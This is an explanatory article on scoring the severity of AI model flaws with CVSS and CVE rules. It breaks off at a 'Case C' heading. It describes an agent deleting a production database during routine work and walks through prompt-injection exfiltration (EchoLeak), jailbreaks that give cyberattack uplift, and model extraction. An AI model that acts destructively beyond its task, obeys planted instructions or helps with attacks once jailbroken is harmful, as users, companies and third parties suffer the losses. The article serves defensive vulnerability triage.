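# Asset-based and harm-based severity scoring for AI model vulnerabilities

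## What a severity score decides and two ways to assign it

A severity score rates how bad the consequences of a flaw or an event are. Security teams have scored software flaws for nearly two decades, most often with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a standard scale from 0 to 10. Companies that develop AI models also need severity scores, but for a wider range of failures. Some of the reports they receive describe ordinary software faults. Others describe behavioral failures, which are outputs or actions that the developer meant to prevent. These can occur while all the surrounding software works as designed, such as when a chatbot explains how to break into a bank.

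There are two broad ways to score a vulnerability. Asset-based scoring rates a flaw by what it exposes or damages: data, accounts, systems, or model weights (the learned numbers that make a model work). Harm-based scoring rates a flaw by the injury to people or society that it enables or has caused. A company's choice between them matters little for most software but can matter a great deal for AI models.

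### What people do with a score

The first use of a severity score is to decide what to fix. *Vulnerability Metrics*, a guide to the ratings published by the US government's National Vulnerability Database, lists two common uses of CVSS: deciding the order of repairs and working out how severe the flaws on one's own systems are.

Severity ratings also affect how much researchers are paid. Many companies run bug bounty programs, which pay outside researchers for the flaws they report. *Beyond CVSS* (Barlow, 2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which a table sets one payment for a "Critical" finding, a lower one for a "High" finding, and so on. When a researcher disputes a score, their payment is therefore often at stake.

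Severity also affects who else learns of a flaw. The CVE Program keeps the public catalogue of known software vulnerabilities, and organizations authorized to add entries should publish a flaw if it could cause significant harm or if other parties need to act on it. Governments have recently begun to learn of flaws too. After a reported jailbreak (a way of prompting a model to do what its safeguards should block) led to the suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its developer, Anthropic, published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, partly so that developers and governments could discuss each jailbreak in consistent terms. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic believed the industry had no consistent way to evaluate jailbreaks or respond to them.

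### Severity, likelihood, risk and priority

A company needs to know both how severe a flaw is and how likely the bad outcome is to occur within some period. Risk combines the two. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026), a paper on AI safety frameworks, takes this definition from ISO/IEC Guide 51, the international standard on safety aspects, which defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. The *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has nearly the same definition for information security.

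The simplest way to combine severity and likelihood is to multiply them. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, does this with a hazard risk index, the product of a hazard's probability and its severity. One of Khlaaf's examples is a language model whose answers encode bias against some groups. Khlaaf rates the severity "Critical", because the bias could lead to physical or mental injury to several people, and the likelihood "Occasional", between one in a thousand and one in ten. The two numbers still need to be kept separate, because flaws with very different severities can have the same product. Suppose one flaw has a one in a thousand chance of costing a company $10 million this year, and another has a one in ten chance of costing it $100,000. Both have an expected loss of $10,000, but the first is a hundred times as severe.

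Likelihood is usually the harder number to estimate. NIST divides it into the chance that a harmful event begins and the chance that the event then does damage. For attacks, analysts judge the adversary's intent, capabilities and targets. For accidents, they rely on historical records, which are sparse for any new kind of system.

Priority is the order in which people act, and it can differ from severity. In June 2026 CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, directed federal agencies to rank their repairs by four factors: whether the public can reach the affected system, whether attackers already exploit the flaw, whether they can automate the exploit, and the technical impact of a successful exploit. Only technical impact is severity. An agency following the directive could well patch a moderate flaw on a public website before a critical one on an isolated machine.

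In practice the terms overlap. The National Vulnerability Database says that CVSS "is not a measure of risk", yet CVSS includes factors for how easily an attacker can exploit a flaw, and CJS counts how easily an attacker can find a jailbreak, both of which relate to likelihood. NIST's guide defines the severity of a vulnerability as the relative importance of fixing it, which sounds more like priority, but adds that the extent of the potential damage can determine it. The guide also says that severity depends on context. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026), a newsletter article for security practitioners, applies this to models: the same jailbreak is a very different event in a customer-service chatbot than in an agent with free access to a company's live systems.

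### The three properties that security scoring protects

Asset-based scoring uses three properties of information, for which NIST's *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* (2004) gives the official US definitions. Confidentiality means preserving authorized limits on who may see information. Integrity means protecting information from improper change or destruction. Availability means timely and reliable access to information. A thief who copies a hospital's patient records breaks confidentiality. Altering the blood types in those records also breaks integrity, and locking the staff out of them breaks availability.

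The NIST standard grades each of these losses by its expected effect on the organization's operations, its assets or individuals. The grade is low if the effect is limited, moderate if it is serious, and high if it is severe or catastrophic. Even here, the grade depends on harm. The analyst starts from the asset but sets the level by the damage to its owner or to the people whose data it holds.

What an asset-based scale covers depends on what counts as an asset. NIST's risk guide includes any resource that an organization values, even its reputation. By that definition, a chatbot's offensive reply damages an asset because it harms the company's reputation, and almost any failure could be scored the same way. But the score would then measure harm to the company's reputation, which may be a poor guide to how badly anyone else is hurt.

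The CVE catalogue has narrower entry criteria. The Erlang Ecosystem Foundation, which assigns CVE entries for software written in the Erlang family of languages, quotes the CVE Program's definition of a vulnerability as a weakness in the computational logic of software or hardware that, when exploited, has a negative impact on confidentiality, integrity or availability. In the program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), determining that something is a vulnerability comes before assigning it an identifier. A failure that affects none of the three properties should therefore have no entry, however much injury it causes, although the Foundation notes that many edge cases depend on the judgment of whoever assigns the entry.

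### Where the two bases agree and where they part

If an online shop's website lets a stranger download customers' card numbers, the card data is the asset, and losing it is more or less the harm. More leaked records mean more victims, so an engineer can rate the leak without knowing what the thief plans to do. Barlow argues more generally that familiar classes of software bug have a stable, objectively measurable effect on the system, and that this is why bounty tables work.

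CVSS applies to some failures of AI systems. In one of Barlow's examples, a prompt injection (an attack that slips unauthorized instructions into what a model reads) makes a shop's chatbot reveal another customer's order, which breaches confidentiality. In a contrasting example, a model produces hateful language on demand. No data leaks and nobody misuses a tool, and the severity depends on where the words appear, such as in the marketing of a children's book or on a page that only employees see. The example is sound, although Barlow writes for Intigriti, a bounty platform that offers to design severity tables for its customers and therefore has a commercial interest in the conclusion that companies need customized tables.

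Engineers have older terms for this difference, safety and security. Khlaaf defines safety as preventing a system from harming its environment, and security as preventing the environment from harming the system. *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (2026), a paper on how to translate the two words into Chinese, credits the same contrast to the computer scientists Bloomfield and Rushby. Khlaaf concludes that security methods are poorly suited to the harms of AI models, because scales such as CVSS rate single vulnerabilities and do not examine the hazards of a whole design. In *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025) instead distinguish the two by intent. They say security involves an asset, an adversary and a weakness the adversary can use, whereas safety concerns unintended harm.

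The same failure can be classified differently under these two distinctions. A jailbreak is a security matter for Lin and colleagues because it has a deliberate attacker, but it may be a safety matter for Khlaaf because its victim may be outside the system. Sorting failures into "safety" and "security" will not settle how to score them, because whether anyone attacked and who was harmed are separate questions.

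The choice of basis matters most for jailbreaks. The attacker only exchanges text with the model, so the lab's servers keep running, its weights stay where they were and no customer's data goes missing. The harm falls on third parties whom the attacker goes on to hurt with what the model supplied. NIST (2025), in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, found that the three traditional properties did not cover this. Alongside attacks on availability, integrity and privacy, it added a category for generative AI called "misuse enablement", in which the attacker tries to get around the owner's restrictions on how a system is used.

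The older properties of confidentiality, integrity and availability can be applied to jailbreaks. *LLM in the Middle* (2025), a review of threats to systems built on language models, uses CVSS to rate jailbreaks as a high loss of integrity and a low loss of confidentiality and availability, because a successful attacker can make the model behave as they wish and may reach some sensitive data. This is a fair reading, since a model that obeys an attacker against its owner's rules has lost integrity in some sense. But the review also found that most forms of jailbreak came out with the same parameters. The rating reflects the attacker's control of the model but not what they got from it, so a jailbreak that produces a rude limerick could receive the same score as one that produces working ransomware.

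### Four cases

The four cases below differ in what is lost, who suffers and whether anyone attacked.

| Case | Asset | Victim | Attacker | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. A hidden instruction in an email makes an assistant send a user's files to an outsider without a click | The user's files | The user, and anyone the files describe | The sender of the email | Private or commercial secrets reach an outsider |
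| B. A prompting technique makes a model give expert-level help with cyberattacks | None that the lab loses, unless its safeguards count as one | Whoever the attacker targets next | The person who writes the prompts | Break-ins that the attacker could not have managed otherwise |
| C. An attacker copies a confidential model through its query interface | The model's weights and design | The lab | The person or company that sends the queries | Loss of a trade secret, and possible misuse of the copy |
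| D. An agent doing routine work deletes a production database | The database | The company that uses the agent, and its customers | None | Lost records and interrupted service |

Case A is possible because a language model receives data and instructions through the same channel, a weakness that NIST says underlies many attacks on language model applications. The outsider sends the user an email containing an instruction to collect recent files and send them to a certain address. When the user later asks the assistant to summarize the inbox, the model processes the email along with the request, treats the planted text as a command and carries it out using the access the user has given it. The user doesn't click on anything, so the standard advice about suspicious links doesn't help. The loss of the files and the harm are almost a single event, though the size of the harm depends on how sensitive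 the files are.

In case B the attacker is the model's own user. The harm is less direct because it comes from what this person does with the model's help, and it may not have happened yet when the report arrives. It also depends on uplift, which is what an attacker can do with the model's help beyond what existing tools already allow. The same output can also serve a defender. Anthropic points out that security professionals develop exploits, the programs that take advantage of a flaw, as part of their daily work, and that a legitimate request differs from a harmful one in who is doing the work and under what authorization. Both details may be missing from a transcript of the jailbreak.

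In case C, the attacker doesn't break into a server but sends the model queries and uses the answers to calculate its parameters or train an imitation. According to NIST, the attacker can typically hope to get a functionally equivalent model, one that performs about as well on the task, but not an exact copy. NIST still counts this as a privacy violation, meaning a loss of confidential information about the model. The lab is harmed first, but others may be harmed later. NIST warns that extraction is often a step toward other attacks, because an attacker who knows the weights can mount more powerful ones. Anyone who holds a copy can also run it without the lab's filters and monitoring, which exposes third parties much as in case B.

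Case D has no attacker. A company gives an agent, a model that carries out tasks by issuing commands, the credentials it needs for maintenance. The agent runs a command that destroys the records in the live production database that customers depend on. The company loses availability and also integrity, which in NIST's definition covers destruction. These are standard security losses, but the case falls outside the CVE definition, which requires a weakness that someone exploits, and outside Lin and colleagues' account of security, which includes an adversary. NIST's risk guide does cover it, because the guide counts human errors and equipment failures as sources of threat. One of the guide's examples is a server outage, which is the same for the people who need the server whether the cause is a denial-of-service attack, a malicious administrator, an honest mistake, a hardware fault or a power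 failure.

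## Recording a reported failure before scoring it

A transcript is rarely enough to score a reported failure. It may not show which version of the model produced the answer, whether the failure happens again on a second try, or whether the answer was correct. The people who receive reports need to establish these facts first, because each can change the score.

Reporting forms differ widely in how much of this they collect. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, compared 12 systems for reporting AI failures and found that their forms had between 7 and 53 fields. They also consulted 49 experts from 32 organizations. People who file reports wanted short forms, while people who receive them wanted detail. The open-source form the researchers built in response has six required fields and up to 30 in total, and shows reporters only the questions that apply to their case. This seems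 a sensible compromise, but the researchers have not yet measured whether it speeds up triage, the sorting of incoming reports.

### What counts as a flaw

In *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024) define a flaw as any unexpected model behavior outside the "defined intent and scope" of the model's design. To make this workable, they want developers to publish detailed model cards, which state a model's purpose and known limits. A reporter would submit the inputs, the outputs and an explanation of how they contradict the card, and would state whether the error is a one-off or systematic. The developer would check that the samples support the claim, then decide whether the behavior violates the card. An independent panel would hear appeals. Software would periodically rerun the accepted samples, since a problem fixed in one version can return in the next.

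This definition is weak because a model has few flaws if its developer promises little. Cattell and colleagues recognize that a sparse model card, like the one for a base model from the French company Mistral, rules out many reports. They partly address this with a "common use" clause, which makes failures at a task reportable once enough people use the model for it. Longpre and colleagues, following their earlier paper, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), accept any flaw, whether or not it has caused harm or involves malice. Their broader definition suits severity scoring better, because a disclaimer on a model card doesn't make bad medical advice less harmful to the person who follows it.

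### The DEF CON exercise

Cattell and colleagues' proposal was tested live in August 2024 at DEF CON, a hacking conference in Las Vegas. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes how 495 participants spent two days looking for flaws in OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI. A second model, WildGuard, screened for harmful prompts and answers. The organizers wrote a deliberately overambitious model card and challenged participants to show where the system fell short of it. Participants filed 200 reports. A panel that included members of OLMo's safety program judged whether each flaw was important, whether the evidence supported it and whether it contradicted the card. The panel paid out $7,400 of a $10,000 prize pool.

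The judges sent most reports back at the first check, usually because the participant had given one example of a known kind of failure without showing a pattern. One working exploit is often enough to prove a software vulnerability, but a language model will produce some bad answers by chance. During the first day the judges introduced two levels of payment, $50 for an interesting single prompt and $500 for a systematic failure. Participants could then mass-produce jailbreaks for $50 each, so by the end of the day the judges had stopped paying $50 for jailbreaks. One security engineer was frustrated by the early rejections and this change, but later collected systematic evidence and earned $2,350.

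Other reports were hard to judge because whether an answer was harmful could depend on why the user wanted it, or on the country, since something illegal or taboo in one may be acceptable in another. Judging some answers also took specialist knowledge, such as knowing whether a chemical formula described a dangerous substance. The system logged every prompt and answer, so the judges could check each report's argument against the data, and in several reports the two didn't match. Participants also had no tool for labeling outputs as safe or unsafe, and McGregor and colleagues think adding one would help more than any other change.

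The exercise is better evidence about judging reports than about how often models fail. The participants were mostly hackers, who concentrated on jailbreaks, and the payment rules changed halfway through.

### Facts that can change the score

Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need more than a model's name to fix a problem. Claude, for example, comes in several families, versions and modes, and people reach it through a website, a programming interface or other companies' products. Most reporting forms collect only the name. Cattell and colleagues point out that users of a hosted model often can't see its version. Those users also can't reproduce a problem once the developer has fixed it. The version can affect the severity score, because a failure that remains only in a retired version may not endanger anyone.

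The product around the model can contribute to a failure in ways other than the access it gives the model. While processing the DEF CON reports, the judges discovered that the safety filter was more permissive than they had expected. When WildGuard flagged a prompt, the system passed it to OLMo again with added instructions to refuse, instead of returning a fixed refusal. Many of the reports therefore partly reflected this setting, and scoring them as failures of OLMo alone would have misattributed them.

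False output can lower the severity score of a supposed leak but raise the score of advice that someone relies on. In CERT Coordination Center's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025), the Chinese developer DeepSeek responds to a report that its model had revealed its "internal parameters" and "system prompt" (the developer's standing instructions). DeepSeek says the model made them up. If so, the jailbreak exposed no asset. At DEF CON, a policy researcher showed that OLMo readily gave legal advice, some of it wrong or invented, and the organizers changed the model card to rule out that use. The errors were part of the danger, and McGregor and colleagues mention two incidents in which lawyers filed court documents citing cases that chatbots had invented.

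The record also needs to identify who is harmed. Longpre and colleagues split their single severity scale into one for individuals and one for society after researchers warned that flattery or subtle misinformation might do little harm to each person but a lot across a population.

### Success over repeated attempts

If a jailbreak succeeds in 5% of attempts, an attacker who makes 20 independent attempts has about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. With 50 attempts, the chance is about 92%. In general, the chance of at least one success in *n* independent attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, where *p* is the success rate per attempt. A jailbreak that usually fails can therefore be almost as useful as one that usually works if an attacker can easily repeat it.

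The formula only holds if the attempts are independent. Suppose a tester tries the technique once on each of 100 harmful requests and gets five answers. Each request may have a one in 20 chance of success, in which case an attacker can get almost any of them answered by retrying. Or the technique may always work on five of the requests and never on the other 95, in which case retrying doesn't help. The tester can find out by repeating each request several times, so a record should include both the number of different requests and the number of attempts at each. A high success rate on one request doesn't show that a technique is a universal jailbreak, which is one that works across many different harmful requests.

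Success rates estimated from small samples are also imprecise. One success in 20 attempts gives an estimate of 5%, with a standard 95% confidence interval of about 0.1% to 25%. Across that interval, the chance of at least one success in another 20 attempts ranges from about 3% to nearly 100%. Wrong answers lower the effective rate. If only half of the answers that get past the safeguards are correct, the 5% falls to 2.5%, and the chance of at least one correct answer in 20 attempts falls from 64% to 40%.

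When a failure needs no attacker, it can occur in any ordinary conversation. An error that occurs once in 100,000 conversations will occur about ten times a day in a product that handles a million a day. These figures describe likelihood, so the record should keep them separate from the severity of each occurrence.

### Choosing the unit

A scorer must also decide which unit to score. If someone reports that a model wrote working malware in response to an unusual prompt, for example, the score depends on which unit the scorer chooses.

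| Unit | What the scorer rates | What can change the score |
|---|---|---|
| One prompt | A single answer | It falls if the same malware is already easy to find |
| One technique | Everything the technique makes the model do | It rises if the technique works on many requests or on other companies' models |
| One model | What the model can do once its safeguards fail | It falls if the model is too weak to write malware that usually runs |
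| One deployed product | The model with its filters, tools and users | It falls if a filter catches the answer, and rises if an agent can run the malware itself |

A single prompt is usually too small a unit to record. Security researchers warned Longpre and colleagues that reports with minor variations in wording could flood a reporting system, and the $50 payments at DEF CON had much the same effect. Cattell and colleagues compare the problem to spam filtering, where a report of an easy method for getting any email through is valuable but a report that one spam email got through is of little use. They make exceptions for outputs that are unacceptable even once. For most jailbreaks, the best unit is probably one technique tested on a named model in a named product, with any success on other models recorded alongside it.

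Under version 4.0 of the CVE Program's rules, two vulnerabilities should have separate entries if one can be fixed without fixing the other. Products share an entry if they are known to share the vulnerable code, and otherwise should have their own. If jailbreaks were eligible, one technique that worked on eight companies' models would probably need eight entries. This would help each company track its own repair but would hide that the same technique worked on all eight. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) recommends coordination centers for this reason. They would label each report by model and type of impact, so that a developer or government agency could subscribe to the labels relevant to it.

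### When a model failure gets a CVE identifier

A CVE identifier is a vulnerability's public catalogue number. The CVE definition of a vulnerability covers weaknesses that damage confidentiality, integrity or availability. It also covers conditions or behaviors that allow "the violation of an explicit or implicit security policy", a part that the Erlang Ecosystem Foundation's wording leaves out. A jailbreak could qualify under that part if a developer's rules about what its model may say count as security policy.

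Under version 4.0 of the rules, which took effect in August 2024, an organization that assigns identifiers must not decide a case based solely on the product's use of AI. If it can't reach a clear decision after a good-faith effort, it should assign an identifier. But it should generally not treat an attack that evades detection as a vulnerability, unless, for example, the product explicitly claims to detect a specific pattern and fails to. A jailbreak that only gets past a safety filter looks much like this kind of evasion, so most such jailbreaks would probably not qualify as vulnerabilities. The CVE Program replaced these rules with version 4.2.0 in August 2026.

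In January 2025 the CVE Board (2025) heard that a working group was still clarifying how the CVE program's rules apply to AI. By October the group had drafted a playbook that concentrated on prompt injection and on faults in how software loads model files. The group told the Board that most problems arise in applications of AI models, not in the models themselves. NVIDIA, which develops models and so has a stake in the matter, likewise argues that models fall outside the purpose of CVE identifiers, because most attacks on them exploit expected behavior. It makes a possible exception for models with a deliberately planted backdoor.

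Individual companies can be stricter than the CVE program about which flaws get identifiers. OpenAI (2025) assigns identifiers for its own products, but its policy excludes jailbreaks, hallucinations and policy bypasses. The CVE rules permit entries for purely hosted services and have a special tag for them, but OpenAI generally assigns none for faults on its own servers. If a hidden instruction in an email made an OpenAI assistant leak a user's files, as in case A, the flaw might get no identifier because the assistant runs on those servers. A missing identifier is therefore weak evidence that a flaw was mild.

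Some failures of machine learning systems have received identifiers. Cattell and colleagues describe one for an attack, similar to case C, that let someone copy an email filter by studying its scores, and another for an attack that used a language model to run code remotely. A method for getting malware past the security company Cylance's detection model did not receive one. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the program more recently gave OpenAI and Anthropic temporary authority to assign identifiers to flaws that their models find in certain software. These identifiers are for software flaws rather than failures of the models.

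### How CERT/CC handles jailbreaks

The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), at Carnegie Mellon University, helps researchers and companies coordinate the disclosure of vulnerabilities. It also publishes its own numbered notes, including some on jailbreaks. *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability*, published in January 2025, covered a single product. A note published in April 2025 covered two techniques. One worked on eight AI services and the other on seven of those eight, with almost the same wording each time.

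CERT/CC put both techniques in one note, gave each its own number and listed every company's status separately. It described the jailbreaks as "of low severity on their own" but warned separately that the same weakness affected much of the industry, which increased the risk of an attack.

Six of the seven companies on the status list had supplied no statement by the note's last revision, and CERT/CC marked them "Unknown". The seventh, DeepSeek, is listed as "Not Affected" by the first technique, although the same note includes it among the services on which the technique worked. DeepSeek's statement called the problem a traditional jailbreak, not an "architectural-level vulnerability", and didn't deny that the jailbreak had succeeded. "Not Affected" seems to reflect DeepSeek's view of what counts as a vulnerability, so a scorer would be wrong to read it as a failed attack.

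### Sending the report to the right scale

A check for child sexual abuse material comes before any scoring. Even possessing such material as evidence may be illegal, so Longpre and colleagues' form stops any submission that involves it and directs the reporter to the appropriate authorities.

For everything else, their form sorts reports by whether harm has already occurred and whether someone with bad intent could use the flaw. These two questions help separate incidents from vulnerabilities, but they put a leak of a user's files (case A) in the same group as a jailbreak that helps with cyberattacks (case B). A scorer needs to tell these cases apart, and can do so by asking three other questions.

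| Question | If yes, score | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Could the failure expose or damage data, weights, accounts or systems? | The exposed asset | A, C, D |
| Could someone use the model's help, or a copy of the model, to hurt others? | The enabled harm | B, C |
| Could the failure hurt someone when nobody is attacking? | The harm without an attacker | D |

A report with more than one "yes", such as case C or case D, should get a separate score for each "yes". A report of a chatbot inventing court cases needs only the third score. If a jailbreak appears to reveal a system prompt, the scorer should rate the harm the jailbreak enables and mark the asset score as provisional until the developer confirms whether the prompt is real.

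## Scoring by the asset exposed

Security teams usually use CVSS to score a failure that could expose or damage data, weights, accounts or systems. The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST) owns and maintains CVSS, and released version 4.0 in November 2023. Intigriti's *Rethinking CVSS scoring systems amidst AI safety and security* still gave that as the latest version in August 2026. Version 4.0 has no metrics specific to AI. Many published scores still use version 3.1, from 2019, which has a formula that anyone can work through by hand.

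### How version 3.1 produces a score

The core of version 3.1 is the base score. To calculate it, a scorer picks a value for each of eight metrics. Seven have numerical weights, and the eighth, Scope, determines which formula applies.

| Metric | What it records | Values and weights |
|---|---|---|
| Attack Vector (AV) | How close the attacker must get to the system | Network 0.85, Adjacent 0.62, Local 0.55, Physical 0.2 |
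| Attack Complexity (AC) | Whether success depends on conditions outside the attacker's control | Low 0.77, High 0.44 |
| Privileges Required (PR) | What access the attacker needs beforehand | None 0.85, Low 0.62 (0.68 if scope changes), High 0.27 (0.5 if scope changes) |
| User Interaction (UI) | Whether another person must take part | None 0.85, Required 0.62 |
| Scope (S) | Whether the damage reaches a system with separate access controls | Unchanged or Changed |
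| Confidentiality (C), Integrity (I), Availability (A) | How much of each property the affected system loses | High 0.56, Low 0.22, None 0 |

FIRST tells scorers to assume that the attacker already knows about the flaw and the system's usual defenses. An attack that works every time therefore has low complexity, even if an expert needed months to find it.

A confidentiality loss is High if the attacker gets everything in the affected system, or gets only part of it but that part is seriously damaging, such as an administrator's password. It is Low if the attacker gets some restricted information but can't choose what, or can get only a limited amount. Integrity and availability levels follow much the same pattern. Scope depends on who controls access. If a flaw in a web application exposes a database that only that application uses, the scope is unchanged, because FIRST treats the two as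 one system.

The scorer first combines the four metrics that describe the attack:

Exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

The three losses go into an impact sub-score (ISS), which the scorer converts into an impact:

ISS = 1 − (1 − C) × (1 − I) × (1 − A)

Impact if scope is unchanged = 6.42 × ISS

Impact if scope changes = 7.52 × (ISS − 0.029) − 3.25 × (ISS − 0.02)¹⁵

If the impact is zero, the base score is zero. Otherwise, the base score is the sum of exploitability and impact, which the scorer multiplies by 1.08 if scope changes. The scorer then caps the result at 10 and rounds it up to one decimal place. FIRST labels scores of 0.1 to 3.9 Low, 4.0 to 6.9 Medium, 7.0 to 8.9 High and 9.0 to 10.0 Critical.

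A flaw with no impact scores 0.0, however easy it is to exploit. For the easiest possible attack with unchanged scope, a High loss in one property scores 7.5, and High losses in all three score 9.8. The second and third losses add less than the first because the formula multiplies together the fractions of each property that remain.

The specification doesn't explain why the weights have these values or why one term has an exponent of 15. According to *Measuring the Common Vulnerability Scoring System Base Score Equation* (Mell, Spring and colleagues, 2022), members of FIRST's CVSS group sorted a set of real vulnerabilities into severity levels in 2014 and 2015, and the group then hired mathematicians to find an equation that roughly reproduced the experts' judgments. Mell and colleagues later had 12 experts from the group compare 66 combinations of metric values, which covered 90% of the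 flaws in the National Vulnerability Database. The formula's scores differed from the nearest set of scores that fitted the experts' combined ranking by 0.13 points on average and 0.40 at most.

This is good evidence that the formula represents its maintainers' opinions about software flaws, but it doesn't show that the scores track the harm people suffer. The group calibrated the formula years before companies sold chatbots built on large language models, so nobody fitted it to jailbreaks.

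Two optional groups of metrics adjust the base score. Temporal metrics can only lower it, for example when the vendor has released a fix. Environmental metrics let an organization that uses the product adapt the score to its circumstances. A hospital that depends heavily on the secrecy of its records can multiply the weight of a confidentiality loss by 1.5.

### What version 4.0 changed

FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* (2023) replaced the Scope metric with a second set of impact metrics. A scorer rates the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability once for the vulnerable system, which contains the flaw, and again for any subsequent systems that the attack damages. In version 3.1, a scorer who found damage in both places recorded only the worse.

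FIRST also stopped using the formula. It grouped about 15 million combinations of metric values into 270 sets of similar severity, asked experts to compare the sets, and used their answers to rank and score them. A calculator now looks up the set's score and adjusts it slightly for the particular combination.

Only some of the metrics in version 4.0 affect the number.

| Group | Who fills it in | Effect on the score |
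|---|---|---|
| Base: how the attack works, and its impact on vulnerable and subsequent systems | Usually the vendor | Changes it |
| Threat: whether anyone has published or used an exploit | The organization using the product | Can lower it, since the default is the worst case |
| Environmental: local defenses, the importance of the asset, and danger to people | The organization using the product | Can raise or lower it |
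| Supplemental: Safety, ease of automation, recovery and other context | The vendor, if it chooses | Never changes it |

The environmental metrics can noticeably change a score. In FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide*, a flaw that gives an attacker complete control of a network device scores 9.3, but only 8.7 for a customer who keeps the device behind a firewall.

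Safety appears in two of the groups but can change the score in only one. Suppose an attacker can alter the dose that a hospital's infusion pump delivers. The manufacturer can record Safety as "Present" in the supplemental group, which does not affect the score. In the environmental group, the hospital can assign the value Safety to the integrity or availability impact on subsequent systems. That value ranks above High, so it can raise the score.

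Both versions of Safety bring some harm to people into CVSS, but only as a yes-or-no question. They use injury categories from IEC 61508, an international standard for the safety of electronic systems, and apply if exploiting the flaw would predictably cause at least a major injury to one person. One broken leg and a hundred deaths therefore get the same value.

### Case A: EchoLeak

The table gives version 3.1 scores for three of the four cases, with the calculations behind them. A score's vector is the set of values that the scorer chooses for the eight metrics.

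| Case | AV, AC, PR and UI | Scope | Losses | Exploitability | Impact | Base score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, as Microsoft scored EchoLeak | Network, Low, None, None | Changed | High confidentiality, Low integrity | 3.89 | 4.72 | 9.3, Critical |
| A, as the National Vulnerability Database scored EchoLeak | Network, Low, None, None | Unchanged | High confidentiality | 3.89 | 3.60 | 7.5, High |
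| B, if the scorer grants no loss | Network, Low, None, None | Unchanged | None | 3.89 | 0 | 0.0, None |
| B, if the output counts as a low integrity loss | Network, Low, None, None | Unchanged | Low integrity | 3.89 | 1.41 | 5.3, Medium |
| C | Network, High, Low, None | Unchanged | High confidentiality | 1.62 | 3.60 | 5.3, Medium |

EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) is a real example of case A, the hidden instruction in an email. It affected Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can draw on a user's emails, documents and chats. As Intruder's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) explains, the instruction took effect when Copilot retrieved the email as background for an answer. The information at risk included chat histories, stored documents and Teams conversations. Microsoft has since fixed the flaw.

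GCVE's database entry *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) includes Microsoft's vector and its score of 9.3. The attack works over a network, has low complexity and needs no privileges or user interaction, so exploitability is 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85, or 3.89. A High loss of confidentiality and a Low loss of integrity give an impact sub-score of 1 − 0.44 × 0.78, or 0.657. Because scope changes, this sub-score converts to an impact of 4.72. Exploitability and impact add up to 8.60, and multiplying by 1.08 gives 9.29, which rounds up to 9.3.

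The National Vulnerability Database scored the same flaw at 7.5, recording no change of scope and no loss of integrity. Adding the change of scope alone would raise the score to 8.6, and adding the integrity loss alone would raise it to 8.2. A scorer could defend either view of scope, depending on whether Copilot and the files it reads count as one system. The disagreement over integrity may be about whether a model has lost integrity when it follows a stranger's instructions, which is also the main difficulty in case B.

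Both scorers recorded that the attack needed no user interaction, which matches the usual description of EchoLeak as a "zero-click" attack. But FIRST's definition of user interaction also covers a process that a user starts, and in case A, nothing happens until the user asks the assistant to summarize the inbox. A strict scorer could therefore choose Required, which would lower Microsoft's 9.3 to 8.2. Version 4.0 handles this better because it has a "Passive" value for users who take part unintentionally, such as by viewing a web page an attacker has altered. Neither Microsoft nor the National Vulnerability Database has published a version 4.0 score for EchoLeak, and INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists that score as pending.

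Despite these disagreements, CVSS works reasonably well here. Every score above is High or Critical, which seems right for a flaw that could send a company's private files to a stranger. Microsoft has also used the vector consistently. STAR Labs' *CVE-2025-59252* (2025) records a later Copilot leak with the same vector and base score. That leak's temporal score is 8.1 because Microsoft had released a fix and no exploit code was available.

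### Case B: a jailbreak that helps with cyberattacks

When a jailbroken model gives expert-level help with cyberattacks, the lab's data, weights and service are unchanged. If a scorer therefore records no loss, the impact is zero and the base score is 0.0.

The alternative is to count the forbidden output as a Low loss of integrity, because the attacker has changed how the model behaves. The impact is then 6.42 × 0.22, or 1.41, and the score is 5.3. But this doesn't fit the specification very well. FIRST defines integrity as the trustworthiness and veracity of information, and a jailbroken model's advice on breaking into a bank may be accurate.

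Other scoring choices move the score further. *LLM in the Middle*, a review, rated the losses from jailbreaks High for integrity and Low for confidentiality and availability, which would give 8.6 with the same attack metrics and unchanged scope. If a technique works only once in 20 attempts, a scorer might rate its attack complexity High because the attacker can't succeed at will. That would lower the 5.3 to 3.7, or Low severity, even if the attacker can easily keep retrying.

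None of these choices concerns what the output lets the attacker do, so very different jailbreaks can get the same score. In *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks*, Mansour Bahar and Wazan (2024) applied CVSS and other established scales to 56 attacks on language models and likewise found that the scores varied little.

A scorer might try to include the eventual break-in by treating the target's computers as damaged systems outside the model. In version 3.1, a change of scope and High ratings for all three impacts would bring the score to 10.0. This is hard to defend under FIRST's rules, which limit impact to the outcome "most directly and predictably associated with the attack" and to what the scorer is confident the attacker can achieve. After the jailbreak, the attacker still has to choose a target and find a way in, perhaps through another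 vulnerability with its own CVSS score. The case for including the break-in is stronger if the model is an agent that carries it out itself.

The Safety value in version 4.0 has similar limits. A scorer can use it only if the flaw also affects the integrity or availability of the vulnerable system, and must then argue that an injury is predictable even though it depends on what a stranger does next.

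### Case C: a copied model

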